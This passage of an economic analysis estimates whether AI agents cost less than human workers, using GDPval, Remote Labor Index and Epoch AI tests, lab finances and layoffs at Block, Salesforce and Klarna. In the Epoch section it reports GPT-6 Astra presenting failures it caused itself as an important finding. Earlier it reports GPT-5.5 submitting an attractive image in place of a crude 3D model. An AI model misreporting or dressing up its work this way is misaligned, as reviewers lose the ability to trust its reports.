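OpenAI researchers applied nearly the same formula to measured costs in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). They collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers, and published results for 220 of them. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied the finished product, such as a report, spreadsheet or set of slides. Other experts from the same occupation then compared the model's product with the human one without being told which was which.

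Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model in the first results, from October 2025. Experts rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

The cost analysis covers only OpenAI's own models. A professional needed 404 minutes for the average task, worth $361 at median wages. An expert needed 109 minutes, worth $86, to assess a model's attempt. GPT-5 did the task for about 76 cents and won 39% of its comparisons, so the expected cost of trying it once was:

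$0.76 + $86 + 61% × $361 = $307

Running GPT-5 cost 474 times less than paying the professional, but the saving was only 15% once the cost of reviewing and redoing its work was included. The wages leave out benefits and overheads, but including them would hardly change the 15% figure, because nearly every cost in the calculation would rise by the same proportion.

| Model | Win rate | Running cost alone: times cheaper than a professional | With review and redoing: times cheaper |
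|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 |

GPT-4o was by far the cheapest model per run, but it failed so often that using it raised the total cost. GPT-5 saved the most money, even though each run cost about 11 times as much as a GPT-4o run.

These figures probably understate the saving. The 39% counts only outright wins, but a firm would also accept work as good as the professional's. The graders were new to each task, so a colleague who knows the work should need less than 109 minutes to review it. The calculation also includes no time for reviewing the professional's own work. Many of GPT-5's losing attempts were usable too. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts re-rate these, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic.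 If the professional redid only 29% of the losing attempts, the cost would fall from $307 to about $150.

However, about 3% of the failures were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud, and the calculation doesn't include the damage these would do. The tasks also came with unusually complete instructions. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length, so that it had to work out more of the context itself.

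GPT-5 is now well over a year old, and much stronger models are on sale. The formula can't be applied to the strongest, GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI reported no GDPval score for it, according to an October 2026 article by EconoTimes. A hypothetical model that succeeded 80% of the time at $10 a run would lower the average cost of a task to $168, less than half the professional's cost, and review would be the largest part of that $168. Even if a model were free and never failed, each task would still cost $86, about a quarter of the professional's cost, unless people spent less time checking the model's work.

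### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on much longer and more varied work. Its 240 projects, most of which freelancers had been paid to do, came from fields such as 3D design, architecture, video and data analysis. The average project took a professional 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, though half cost $200 or less. Three evaluators compared the AI's work on each project with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that passed.

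In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. By July 2026 Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Newer models such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra would probably score higher.

The agents also had larger budgets in the July tests. The original limit was $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. In July it was $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because of its higher token prices. Each agent could work for up to 24 hours, while a second agent criticised its work and sent it back for revision. Some of the improvement therefore came from using more tokens, which the buyer would have to pay for.

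The formula gives a rough idea of whether trying Fable 5 on every project would save money. At a success rate of 15.8% and an average price of $632.60, the run and the review together would have to cost less than $100 per project. For Opus 4.8, the limit is $53. The spending caps were $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for Opus 4.8. Average spending was presumably lower, but paying a person to check the results would leave little or no room for savings.

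This estimate is based on the freelance work in the index, which is cheap, at about $22 an hour on average. If the same 28.9 hours cost an employer $60 each, a project would cost $1,734 and the limit for Fable 5 would rise to $274, so an agent that costs too much to replace a freelancer could still be worth using in place of an employee. The estimate also assumes that agents succeed equally often on cheap and expensive projects. In the first tests, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but only 1.2% of their total value, so its successes were mostly on the cheaper ones.

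A sensible firm would try an agent only on selected projects. If it knew in advance which 15.8% of projects Fable 5 could complete, it could send only those and save most of their cost. Early agents' success in types of work such as audio editing, image generation and report writing offers some guidance. The length of a project is a poor guide, since the Center for AI Safety reports that agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that took people longer, whereas in GDPval the models did best on tasks of under two hours.

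It is also hard to leave the checking to another AI. An automated judge built for the index and calibrated on older models passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human evaluators had accepted only 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model the client had ordered was crude. A reviewer had to open the model in the right software to notice. As long as this kind of inspection needs a skilled person, better agents will reduce the cost of redoing work but will not remove the cost of reviewing it.

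### Tests at a workplace

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards that apply to employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October the two leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these products if an employee had handed it in, so the success rate in the cost formula was close to zero, not 65%. The agent's value therefore depends on how much quicker it is to repair its draft than to start from nothing.

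Fixing an AI agent's mistakes sometimes takes expertise. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A reviewer who knew the field less well might have believed it.

The two November models did not change the overall result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including both of them, and found that none met the standard for an employee. But Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work.

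Progress on other tasks may be similarly gradual. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks. It found that capabilities mostly improve steadily across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. In terms of the formula, one task after another would pass the success rate at which an agent pays for itself.

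For some work, an agent is already the obvious choice. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, concluded from its own tests that GPT-6 Astra could automate much of OpenAI's AI engineering. Software suits agents unusually well because tests catch many failures at little cost. Firms also pay for agents only when they have work for them, an advantage that cost-per-task figures don't include. A company that needs forty hours of translation one month and none the next doesn't have to pay anyone for the idle month. Agents also keep getting faster. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of office work on a computer, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

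### From a task to a job

Firms hire people for whole jobs, and most jobs include many kinds of task. Suppose an employee works 2,000 hours a year at a loaded wage of $60 an hour, which costs the firm $120,000. If 40% of those hours, or 800, go to tasks like the quick-to-check one, the employee does 200 such tasks a year. The agent saves $130 on each, or $26,000 a year.

This saving is almost entirely the employee's time. Each task still needs half an hour of review and, on average, 1.2 hours of rework, so the agent frees 2.3 of the original four hours. Over 200 tasks, it frees 460 hours, worth $27,600, and costs $1,600 to run. If the employee's pay stays the same and the firm finds no useful way to use that time, its costs rise by $1,600.

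Firms can turn the saved hours into money more easily when teams are larger. Ten such employees would gain 4,600 hours, equal to 2.3 jobs. The firm could manage with eight people and save $240,000 in pay. After paying $16,000 for the agent, it would save $224,000, or 19% of the team's original cost. With four employees, the agent frees 1,840 hours, slightly less than one full job, so the firm could cut a job only if the remaining three worked a little more. These figures don't show whether firms would cut jobs or just hire fewer people.

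The next table shows how the result for one employee changes with the share of the job that suits the agent.

| Share of hours the agent takes on | Human hours still needed | Saving if the firm can cut all the freed hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,770 | $13,000 |
| 40% | 1,540 | $26,000 |
| 80% | 1,080 | $52,000 |
| 100% | 850 | $65,000 |

Even if every task suited the agent, people would still spend 850 hours reviewing and redoing its work, so a department of 100 would shrink to 43. The agent could replace the whole job only if it were reliable enough that nobody needed to check or repair its work.

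No current benchmark comes close to testing a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) review GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* They point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not mean that AI could automate a digital profession from end to end. GDPval leaves out work that requires communicating with other people or a lot of unwritten knowledge. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve dealing with the client or working in a team.

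Firms can reorganise work to suit the agents, for example by giving all the client meetings to one person and all the routine documents to an agent. The freelance marketplace Upwork is trying to sell work divided this way. One of its executives estimates that the jobs on the platform break down into 500 to 1,000 recurring tasks, according to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*. Upwork then has to know which tasks an agent can finish alone and how much human time the others need. Someone also has to hand out the pieces of each job and put the results together. If that takes the employee in the example one hour for each of the 200 tasks, it uses up 200 of the 460 hours the agent had freed.

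## How much payroll would have to move, and who keeps the saving

If firms are to pay for AI out of wages, the number of jobs they must cut depends on how much AI sellers earn from each one. That amount is the worker's yearly pay multiplied by the share kept, meaning the fraction of a replaced worker's pay that ends up as AI sellers' revenue:

Jobs = required revenue / (share kept × yearly pay)

Ivezic (2026), in *Paying for AI Data Centers Takes 250M Jobs. US Has 159M*, puts required revenue at $2.5 trillion a year. If each job pays $100,000, reaching that revenue means replacing 25 million jobs if AI sellers keep all of the replaced pay, and 250 million if they keep a tenth. The United States has about 159 million payroll jobs.

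*AI has a $2.5 trillion problem* (Collins, 2026) and *AI Revenue Target Equals 250 Million Jobs* (Blake, 2026) both lead with the larger figure, 250 million jobs, which makes it look impossible to pay for the investment out of payroll savings. The smaller figure, 25 million, would be about one American job in six, which would be an enormous upheaval but is arithmetically possible.

The pay assumption is reasonable for the United States, where $15 trillion of compensation across 159 million jobs averages about $94,000 per job. "Jobs" means full-time equivalents, so ten people who each lose a tenth of their paid hours count as one job. Revenue that doesn't come from replaced pay should be subtracted before calculating the number of jobs. If advertising, personal subscriptions and extra output brought in $1 trillion of the $2.5 trillion, the range would fall to 15–150 million jobs.

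### Testing the $2.5 trillion

Ivezic's article, published on 26 September 2026, describes the $2.5 trillion as what AI firms need each year to justify today's spending. Collins instead compares the 250 million jobs with the $1.5 trillion that AI infrastructure has cost so far, which is a mismatch. If running costs take 40% of revenue, sales of $2.5 trillion would leave $1.5 trillion, enough for the owners to recover their whole outlay in one year. At the base-case rate of $440 billion a year for each trillion invested, $1.5 trillion of equipment needs about $660 billion a year.

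The $2.5 trillion figure makes more sense if spending continues. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) cites projections that Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will together spend more than $800 billion in 2026. If they kept spending at that rate, the equipment in use would eventually have to bring in about $1.8 trillion of revenue a year. The required revenue would reach $2.5 trillion if the industry spent about $1.1 trillion a year, which is plausible because other companies are also building and these five are still increasing their spending.

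Van Nieuwerburgh also estimates that the United States will complete 183 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2032, at about $41 billion per gigawatt. Together they would cost $7.5 trillion, roughly two thirds of it for computing equipment and the rest for buildings and power. If the equipment lasts five years and everything else twenty, the formula gives required revenue of about $2.7 trillion a year.

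Other estimates are both lower and higher. A study covered in International Business Times' *The AI Spending Boom Could Come At A Huge Cost* (2026) found that data centre owners need $8.5 trillion through 2030, or about $1.7 trillion a year if that covers five years. It forecast that they would get only $3.6 trillion. The $3.55 trillion in EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026) comes from a Columbia Business School model, probably a later version of Van Nieuwerburgh's, with 188 gigawatts in operation. Bain's $6 trillion is higher still because Bain assumes the returns of a successful cloud business.

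The next table converts several of these targets into jobs at $100,000 each.

| Required revenue per year | Sellers keep all of the pay | Sellers keep 30% | Sellers keep 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.66 trillion (equipment bought so far) | 7 million | 22 million | 66 million |
| $2.5 trillion (Ivezic) | 25 million | 83 million | 250 million |
| $3.55 trillion (Columbia model) | 36 million | 118 million | 355 million |
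| $6 trillion (Bain) | 60 million | 200 million | 600 million |

The highest revenue target would require replacing nine times as many jobs as the lowest. If AI companies kept a tenth of the saving instead of all of it, ten times as many jobs would have to be replaced to reach the same target. The two assumptions matter about equally, but analysts have put far more work into the revenue target than into the share of the saving that AI companies keep.

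### The customers are global, and so is the pay

AI companies sell to the whole world, so comparing 250 million jobs with the American workforce alone is misleading. But jobs elsewhere pay less, so AI would have to replace more of them to bring in the same revenue. World pay of $55–60 trillion, divided among roughly 3.6 billion workers, averages about $16,000 a year. At that rate, earning $2.5 trillion would require replacing about 156 million jobs, even if AI sellers kept all the saved pay.

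Comparing sums of money is easier because it avoids choosing a typical salary. If AI sellers keep the whole saving, firms would have to cut $2.5 trillion of pay, or 4–5% of the world's total. If sellers keep 30%, the cut rises to $8.3 trillion, or around 15%. If they keep 10%, it rises to $25 trillion, which is well over 40% of the world's pay and more than the entire American wage bill.

Low wages also limit where an agent is worth buying. In the earlier example of a four-hour task that is quick to check, an $8 run saves 2.3 hours of human time. That time is worth $138 at $60 an hour, but $6.90 at $3 an hour, which is less than the price of the run. Token prices differ little between countries, so at today's prices, replacing a large part of the world's workforce with this agent would cost more than it saves, even if the agent can do the work.

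The investment firm PIMCO considers a smaller sum in *The Economics of AI Scale*. It estimates that $200 billion of spending on servers could serve 4.9 billion monthly users, who would bring in about $1.2 trillion a year at $20 a month each. If labour savings were AI's only benefit, PIMCO calculates, the labour share of American income would have to fall by 4 percentage points to support that revenue. That share fell by 5 points between 2000 and 2010, when outsourcing shrank American manufacturing.

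This calculation assumes that each dollar of lost pay becomes a dollar of AI revenue. If AI sellers received only half of the lost pay, workers would have to lose $2.4 trillion in pay and the labour share would fall by 8 percentage points. The other half would go to the firms that bought the AI as profit, or to their customers as lower prices.

### Market sizes built on wages

Some companies present the wage bill as their market. Mechanize, a startup founded to build training environments for AI agents, said in its April 2025 launch announcement that American workers earn about $18 trillion a year and workers worldwide about $60 trillion, and called the market potential absurdly large. The world figure agrees with the estimate above. The American figure is higher than the $15 trillion of employee compensation in the national accounts, but the difference hardly matters at this scale.

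Anthropic has reportedly used a similar argument. In August 2026 The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the company would probably tell investors its total addressable market exceeded $30 trillion. An addressable market is the yearly revenue a company would have if it served every possible customer, so it is a ceiling, not a forecast. Dina (2026) explains in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* that the estimate counts all the work AI models could complete, not what firms now spend on software. The 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares, had combined revenue of $2.4 trillion last year, less than a twelfth of $30 trillion.

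The $30 trillion figure is more than half of what everyone on Earth earns from work in a year, including farmers, nurses and builders. Fred Hickey, who edits an investment newsletter, called it absurd because the American economy produces only $32.5 trillion a year, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*. World pay is a fairer comparison because Anthropic has customers around the world.

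The figure became public through unnamed sources two months before Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October, so it is safer to treat it as a reported sales pitch than as a published estimate. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*, notes that Anthropic is more cautious in the prospectus, where it expects revenue growth to slow, possibly significantly, as the market matures.

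Even if AI could do all $30 trillion of this work, AI sellers would collect only part of the wage bill. If a customer replaces $100 of paid work with an agent that costs $6, payroll falls by $100, but AI sellers receive $6. The customer no longer spends the other $94 on that work. If sellers receive 6% of the pay they replace, replacing $30 trillion would bring in $1.8 trillion a year, less than Ivezic's target. Replacing all $60 trillion in Mechanize's estimate would bring in $3.6 trillion.

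A company's addressable market can be a poor guide to its sales. Before its 2019 share sale, Uber claimed a market of $6 trillion, based on the value of all the miles that people travel by car and public transport. Its revenue in 2024 was about $44 billion, or 0.7% of that. The same percentage of $30 trillion would be $220 billion, far less than Anthropic would need by 2030 to justify its current share price. Uber is only one example, but Alex Brunicki, an investor at Backed VC, told Nolan that professional investors build their own cash flow models from contracts and planned products and treat addressable market figures more as a mission statement.

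### What sets the share kept

The worker's wage limits what a customer will pay for an agent, but the limit is lower than the wage. In the four-hour example the worker costs $240, and the firm still has to pay for review and for redoing the failures:

Highest price = success rate × worker's cost − cost of review = 70% × $240 − $30 = $138

This is the pay the agent actually frees. The share kept is the price divided by $138. The table shows how many full-time jobs at $120,000 a year it would take to produce $2.5 trillion from this kind of work.

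| Price per task | Share kept | Customer saves per task | Jobs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 6% | $130 | 359 million |
| $20 | 14% | $118 | 144 million |
| $50 | 36% | $88 | 58 million |
| $80 | 58% | $58 | 36 million |
| $138 | 100% | nothing | 21 million |

The $8 price follows from what OpenAI charges for tokens, so Ivezic's tenth is, if anything, too high for tasks like this one. The task is only an illustration, but measured costs also suggest a lower share. In OpenAI's GDPval tests, an attempt by GPT-5 cost 76 cents and freed about $55 of a professional's time on average, so the cost was 1.4% of the value of the time freed. Newer models cost more per task and free more time, so that share has probably changed a good deal since.

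A seller won't accept less than the cost of running the model for long. At Anthropic's ratio of just under 19 cents of running cost per dollar of sales, the $8 run would cost about $1.50 to serve. The $8 price is more than five times that cost but only 6% of what the customer could afford to pay. **A lab can therefore have a large profit margin on each sale while keeping very little of the wage it replaces.** If competition pushed the price down to $1.50, reaching $2.5 trillion would take 1.9 billion jobs, more than half of all the jobs in the world.

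Several things push the price down. Many customers use both OpenAI and Anthropic and switch work between them when a new model comes out, according to Sacra. Anthropic cut its prices in the third quarter, and OpenAI halved the price of a new model on the day Anthropic filed its prospectus, the Chinese business news site Yicai reported alongside *Anthropic更新招股书* (2026).

Open-weight models also put pressure on prices. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so any cloud company can run the models and compete to offer them for less. Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, released the open-weight Kimi K3 in July 2026, and American providers such as Fireworks now sell access to it from servers in the United States. Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on an earlier version of Kimi. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading American ones, but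 that lag may not matter to a firm that wants to automate invoices. Brunicki also expects cheaper industry-specific models built on open systems to limit how much of the labour market Anthropic can capture.

Large customers can also bargain. Anthropic got about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from its five biggest customers. Some customers are also rivals. Sacra reports that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. A lab that enters its customers' markets can also collect the application maker's share of the price, but it risks losing those customers to another lab.

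Replaced workers can lower the most that a firm will pay for the agent by accepting lower wages. Suppose they offer to do the four-hour task for $40 an hour instead of $60. The worker's cost falls to $160, and if the reviewer's pay stays the same, the agent's price limit drops from $138 to $82. A one-third pay cut therefore reduces the limit by about 40%. A seller could still charge $8 for the run, but no longer $100. Successful automation thus reduces the wage bill on which the market-size estimates depend.

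### How sellers could keep more

Prices approach running costs only if sellers have computing power to spare. When capacity is short, a lab that serves one more customer must turn another away, and it can charge whatever the last customer is willing to pay. Capacity was short in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing at higher prices, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

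But the extra money went mostly to the owners of the chips, because chips were scarce. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the second quarter to the third, while its computing costs rose by $4.3 billion, so about 80 cents of each additional dollar went to suppliers. This is bad for Anthropic's shareholders, but it helps the data centres pay for themselves. However, the investment boom is meant to end the shortage. If the industry builds anything close to 183 gigawatts, demand will have to grow as quickly for scarcity to keep supporting prices.

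AI sellers also keep a larger share of the saving when agents use more computing, even without a shortage. The $80 price in the table is what the 400-step run costs at current token prices. Because the task needs ten times as much AI, sellers receive 58% of the freed pay, and a good part of that money reaches data centre owners. The case for payroll savings funding the investment is strongest if agents remain expensive to run but still cost less than people. Falling token prices help customers but make this combination hard to sustain.

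A lab with a lasting lead in quality could charge more. Suppose a rival's agent completes 60% of the four-hour tasks and the leader's completes 70%. The leader's agent saves the customer another $24 of rework per task, so if the rival charges $8, the leader can charge up to $32. Charging $32 would raise the share the lab keeps from 6% to 23% and lower the jobs needed from 359 million to 90 million. Customers do pay such premiums. For example, Anthropic charges $2 per million input tokens for Sonnet 5.5 and $10 for the stronger Fable 5.1.

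However, the premium depends on the gap between the two agents, not on the worker's wage. If the rival catches up, the premium disappears even though the agent is as useful as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks this partly explains why Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, when users disliked several of its Opus models and OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. Even when the lead changes hands this often, it can be very profitable for the company that holds it, but that company must spend heavily on its next model to stay ahead.

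Sellers could also charge for results instead of tokens. An insurer might pay $50 for each claims letter an agent settles, and would compare that price with the cost of a clerk rather than the cost of computing. In the four-hour example, a seller charging $50 per success would collect an average of $35 per attempt, or 25% of the freed pay. That is over four times what it gets from selling tokens, but the seller would bear the cost of failed attempts. Both sides would also need a reliable way to decide whether the agent has succeeded, which is easier for a settled claim than for a marketing plan.

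Competition can still push down result-based prices. If the work costs $8 in tokens, a second application maker can use the same model and charge $40 for the result, and a third can charge $30. The price stays high only where the seller has something others can't easily copy, such as access to a customer's data or a long history of few errors.

Anthropic's pricing still follows computing use. Usage charges made up 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions made up 21%. For hosted agents, it charges 8 cents per hour of activity on top of the token charges. An agent active for 2,000 hours, a full working year, would bring in $160 from the hourly fee, whether it did the work of a clerk or a lawyer.

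### What the labs' accounts show

The two largest labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, had very different third quarters. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, including about $2 billion of non-cash costs for matching charitable donations, but its adjusted operating margin was 15%. OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026).

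| | Anthropic, third quarter 2026 | OpenAI, third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | about $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |
| Adjusted costs per dollar of revenue | $0.85 | $2.09 |

Together the two labs spent about $1.31 for each dollar of revenue. This figure is approximate because the companies may adjust their results differently, but the combined loss is too large for accounting differences to explain. At current prices, customers' payments do not yet cover the full cost of serving them and developing the next models.

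OpenAI's loss is weaker evidence about wages than it looks, because most of ChatGPT's more than a billion weekly users don't pay, and the cost of serving them doesn't depend on what a firm would pay to replace a clerk. OpenAI's ratio of costs to revenue has also improved. In 2025 it spent $34 billion and had revenue of $13.07 billion, or $2.60 in costs for each dollar of revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, so much of the money OpenAI lost was income for Microsoft.

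Anthropic is the better test because it sells mainly to businesses. Parekh reports that its computing cost per dollar of revenue fell from $2.51 at the start of 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. This is strong evidence that a lab can earn much more from customers than it spends on computing, despite the competition. The cost rose again in the third quarter, to 58 cents. One quarter of data isn't enough to tell whether the rise was a temporary result of the short-term contracts, as Anthropic maintains, or the start of a longer decline in margins caused by price cuts.

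Most of that computing goes into research, so these ratios don't measure the margin on serving customers. Rolfes estimated a gross margin of about 44% before the accounts were public, and the accounts suggest a higher one. Neither margin measures the share of the payroll saving that Anthropic keeps, because its customers don't publish how much pay its agents have replaced.

The computing contracts will make all this matter more. Anthropic's commitments have grown from roughly $800 billion in the October prospectus to about $901 billion. Some of this may never fall due, because in early November about $213.8 billion either depended on conditions, such as partners finding finance or finishing the buildings, or came with a right to terminate. But Tully found that Anthropic cannot cancel about $441 billion, or 70%, of the $630 billion in its seven largest computing contracts.

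Customers have promised Anthropic much less in return. At the end of September, their signed contracts were worth $13.8 billion in future revenue. But Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, before the money from its share sale, so it can survive a bad year or two.

Long contracts to rent computing could also push AI prices down. While computing is scarce, a lab with a long contract at a moderate rent has an advantage over rivals who have to buy at short notice. But if demand falls short, Anthropic owes the rent whether or not it uses the machines, so serving another customer on idle ones adds almost nothing to its costs. It would then gain from accepting nearly any price, as would every other lab with similar contracts.

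Anthropic's payments under its computing commitments average about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. To keep computing at 48–58% of revenue, as in the last two quarters, Anthropic would need sales of $200–240 billion a year, compared with a current pace of $81 billion. To supply all the additional revenue by replacing workers who earn $100,000 a year, firms would have to cut 1.2–1.6 million jobs if they paid Anthropic everything they saved, or 12–16 million if they paid it a tenth.

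## Whether firms are moving payroll to AI

American employers have blamed AI for roughly 200,000 layoffs since mid-2023, according to The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here*. If each job paid $100,000, those workers earned $20 billion a year in total. Even if AI sellers received all of that money, it would make up less than a sixth of OpenAI and Anthropic's current combined sales.

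Announcements of AI-related job cuts have picked up. Companies announced about 16,000 a month in the first eight months of 2026, or 128,000 in all. But employers lay off about 1.7 million workers in a typical month, so the cuts they attribute to AI are only about 1% of the total.

These counts are a poor measure of how much payroll has moved to AI because they rely on the reasons employers give and mix cases that affect AI sellers' revenue very differently.

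| What the firm does | Where the pay goes |
|---|---|
| Replaces workers with AI that does their work | AI sellers get part of it, and the firm or its customers keep the rest |
| Leaves jobs unfilled because AI does the work | The same, but only as people leave or the firm grows |
| Cuts payroll to afford its AI spending | To AI sellers or equipment makers, even if AI can't do the work |
| Cuts payroll for other reasons and cites AI | The firm keeps all of it |

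Jobs that firms leave unfilled are the hardest to count because nobody announces them. According to *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026), about 2.1% of American employees quit in October 2026. At that monthly rate, a firm that replaced nobody who quit would shrink by more than a fifth in a year without layoffs.

### Block

Block, the payments company that owns Square and Cash App, made the best-known cut. On 26 February 2026, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that it would shrink from more than 10,000 employees to fewer than 6,000. He said the business was strong and AI tools let a smaller team do more. He also predicted that most companies would make similar cuts within a year (Angelo, 2026, *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff*). Nine months later, the national layoff rate is still close to its historic low.

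Bloomberg's *Dorsey's 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) described a widespread suspicion that companies were presenting ordinary cost-cutting as technological progress. Block's history gives this suspicion some support. The company had 13,000 employees in late 2023, when Dorsey admitted that it had grown faster than its business, and it cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*. Less than three weeks before Block announced the 4,000 cuts, Fortune (2026) reported that up to 10% of the staff were at risk in a broader overhaul.

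Amrita Ahuja, Block's chief financial officer, answered the doubters in an interview with Estrada (2026), *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*, by pointing to gross profit per employee. It was about $500,000 in 2019, $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and Block expected it to reach about $2 million in 2026. The expected doubling in 2026 is weak evidence, because going from 10,000 employees to 6,000 raises the ratio by two thirds even if nobody works any better, and the 18% growth in gross profit that Block expected accounts for the rest. The earlier rise is more informative, though the 2024 and 2025 layoffs contributed to it too.

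Ahuja also said that AI tools had raised productivity per engineer by 40% since September 2025. If so, Block could do the same engineering work with 29% fewer engineers. That would justify a large cut, but a smaller one than Block made across the company.

Better evidence came after the cut, in a letter to shareholders filed with Block's *Form 8-K* (2026). The company reported that each engineer was making over 2.5 times as many changes to its live software in mid-April as in January. If Block kept 60% of its engineers, total changes still rose by half. Failures after a change were more than 70% rarer in the first quarter than a year earlier, which Block credited partly to AI and partly to a wider effort on reliability. An AI tool called Builderbot was making 15% of the changes, with people giving only the final approval. However, a team can easily make more changes without building anything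 more useful.

Block has kept growing. In the third quarter, its gross profit rose 22% to $3.24 billion while spending on product development fell 11% to $636 million. 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, concluded that AI and automation were making up for the smaller staff. But Shaju and Srivastava (2026), in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*, credited Cash App and steady consumer spending. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributed the rise in operating profit almost entirely to Cash App's lending, where new loans grew 40%. A lender can make many more loans with its existing software, so these results would look much the same if Block had simply been overstaffed.

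Block expects the February cut to save $800–900 million a year, or at least $200,000 for each of the 4,000 jobs. The one-off cost was $495 million, which the savings would cover in about seven months. A tenth of the savings would give AI sellers $80–90 million a year. Some of the money goes back into pay, since Ahuja planned to hire senior AI engineers and expand sales and marketing, according to Banking Dive.

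Block's operating costs have risen despite the layoffs. Its gross profit was about $580 million higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, but its adjusted operating income was only about $440 million higher, which implies that these costs grew by about $140 million. Growing loan losses are probably one reason. Without the savings from the layoffs, the increase would have been about $350 million.

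In November Block cut jobs again, in customer operations, risk operations and training. According to Baller Alert, citing a Business Insider report, the internal notice mentioned "using better tools to handle routine tasks" but not AI. AI may well have replaced these workers, yet a count based on employers' announcements could miss them. Employers' statements can therefore understate AI's effect as well as overstate it.

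Block probably made its cut partly to replace workers with AI and partly to correct earlier over-hiring. The company has begun selling its internal AI tools to other businesses through a platform called Builderlab, which gives it a commercial reason to credit AI with the savings.

### Salesforce, Klarna and Meta

The software company Salesforce has the same incentive, because it sells AI agents for customer service. In September 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said that agents had allowed it to reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. This is closer to direct replacement than Block's cut, because the agents answer the kinds of questions the staff used to answer. But the company said it had stopped refilling support posts and moved hundreds of people into sales, professional services and other work. Its payroll therefore fell by fewer than 4,000 salaries.

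In 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the focus on cost had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began recruiting human agents again. Its total workforce still kept falling, mostly because it did not replace people who left.

Klarna's figures also show that payroll can fall much less than headcount. In November 2025 it reported that its headcount had fallen from 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907, while average pay had risen from $126,000 to $203,000. Multiplying headcount by average pay gives a wage bill of about $696 million in 2022 and $590 million in 2025, a fall of 15%, compared with 47% for headcount.

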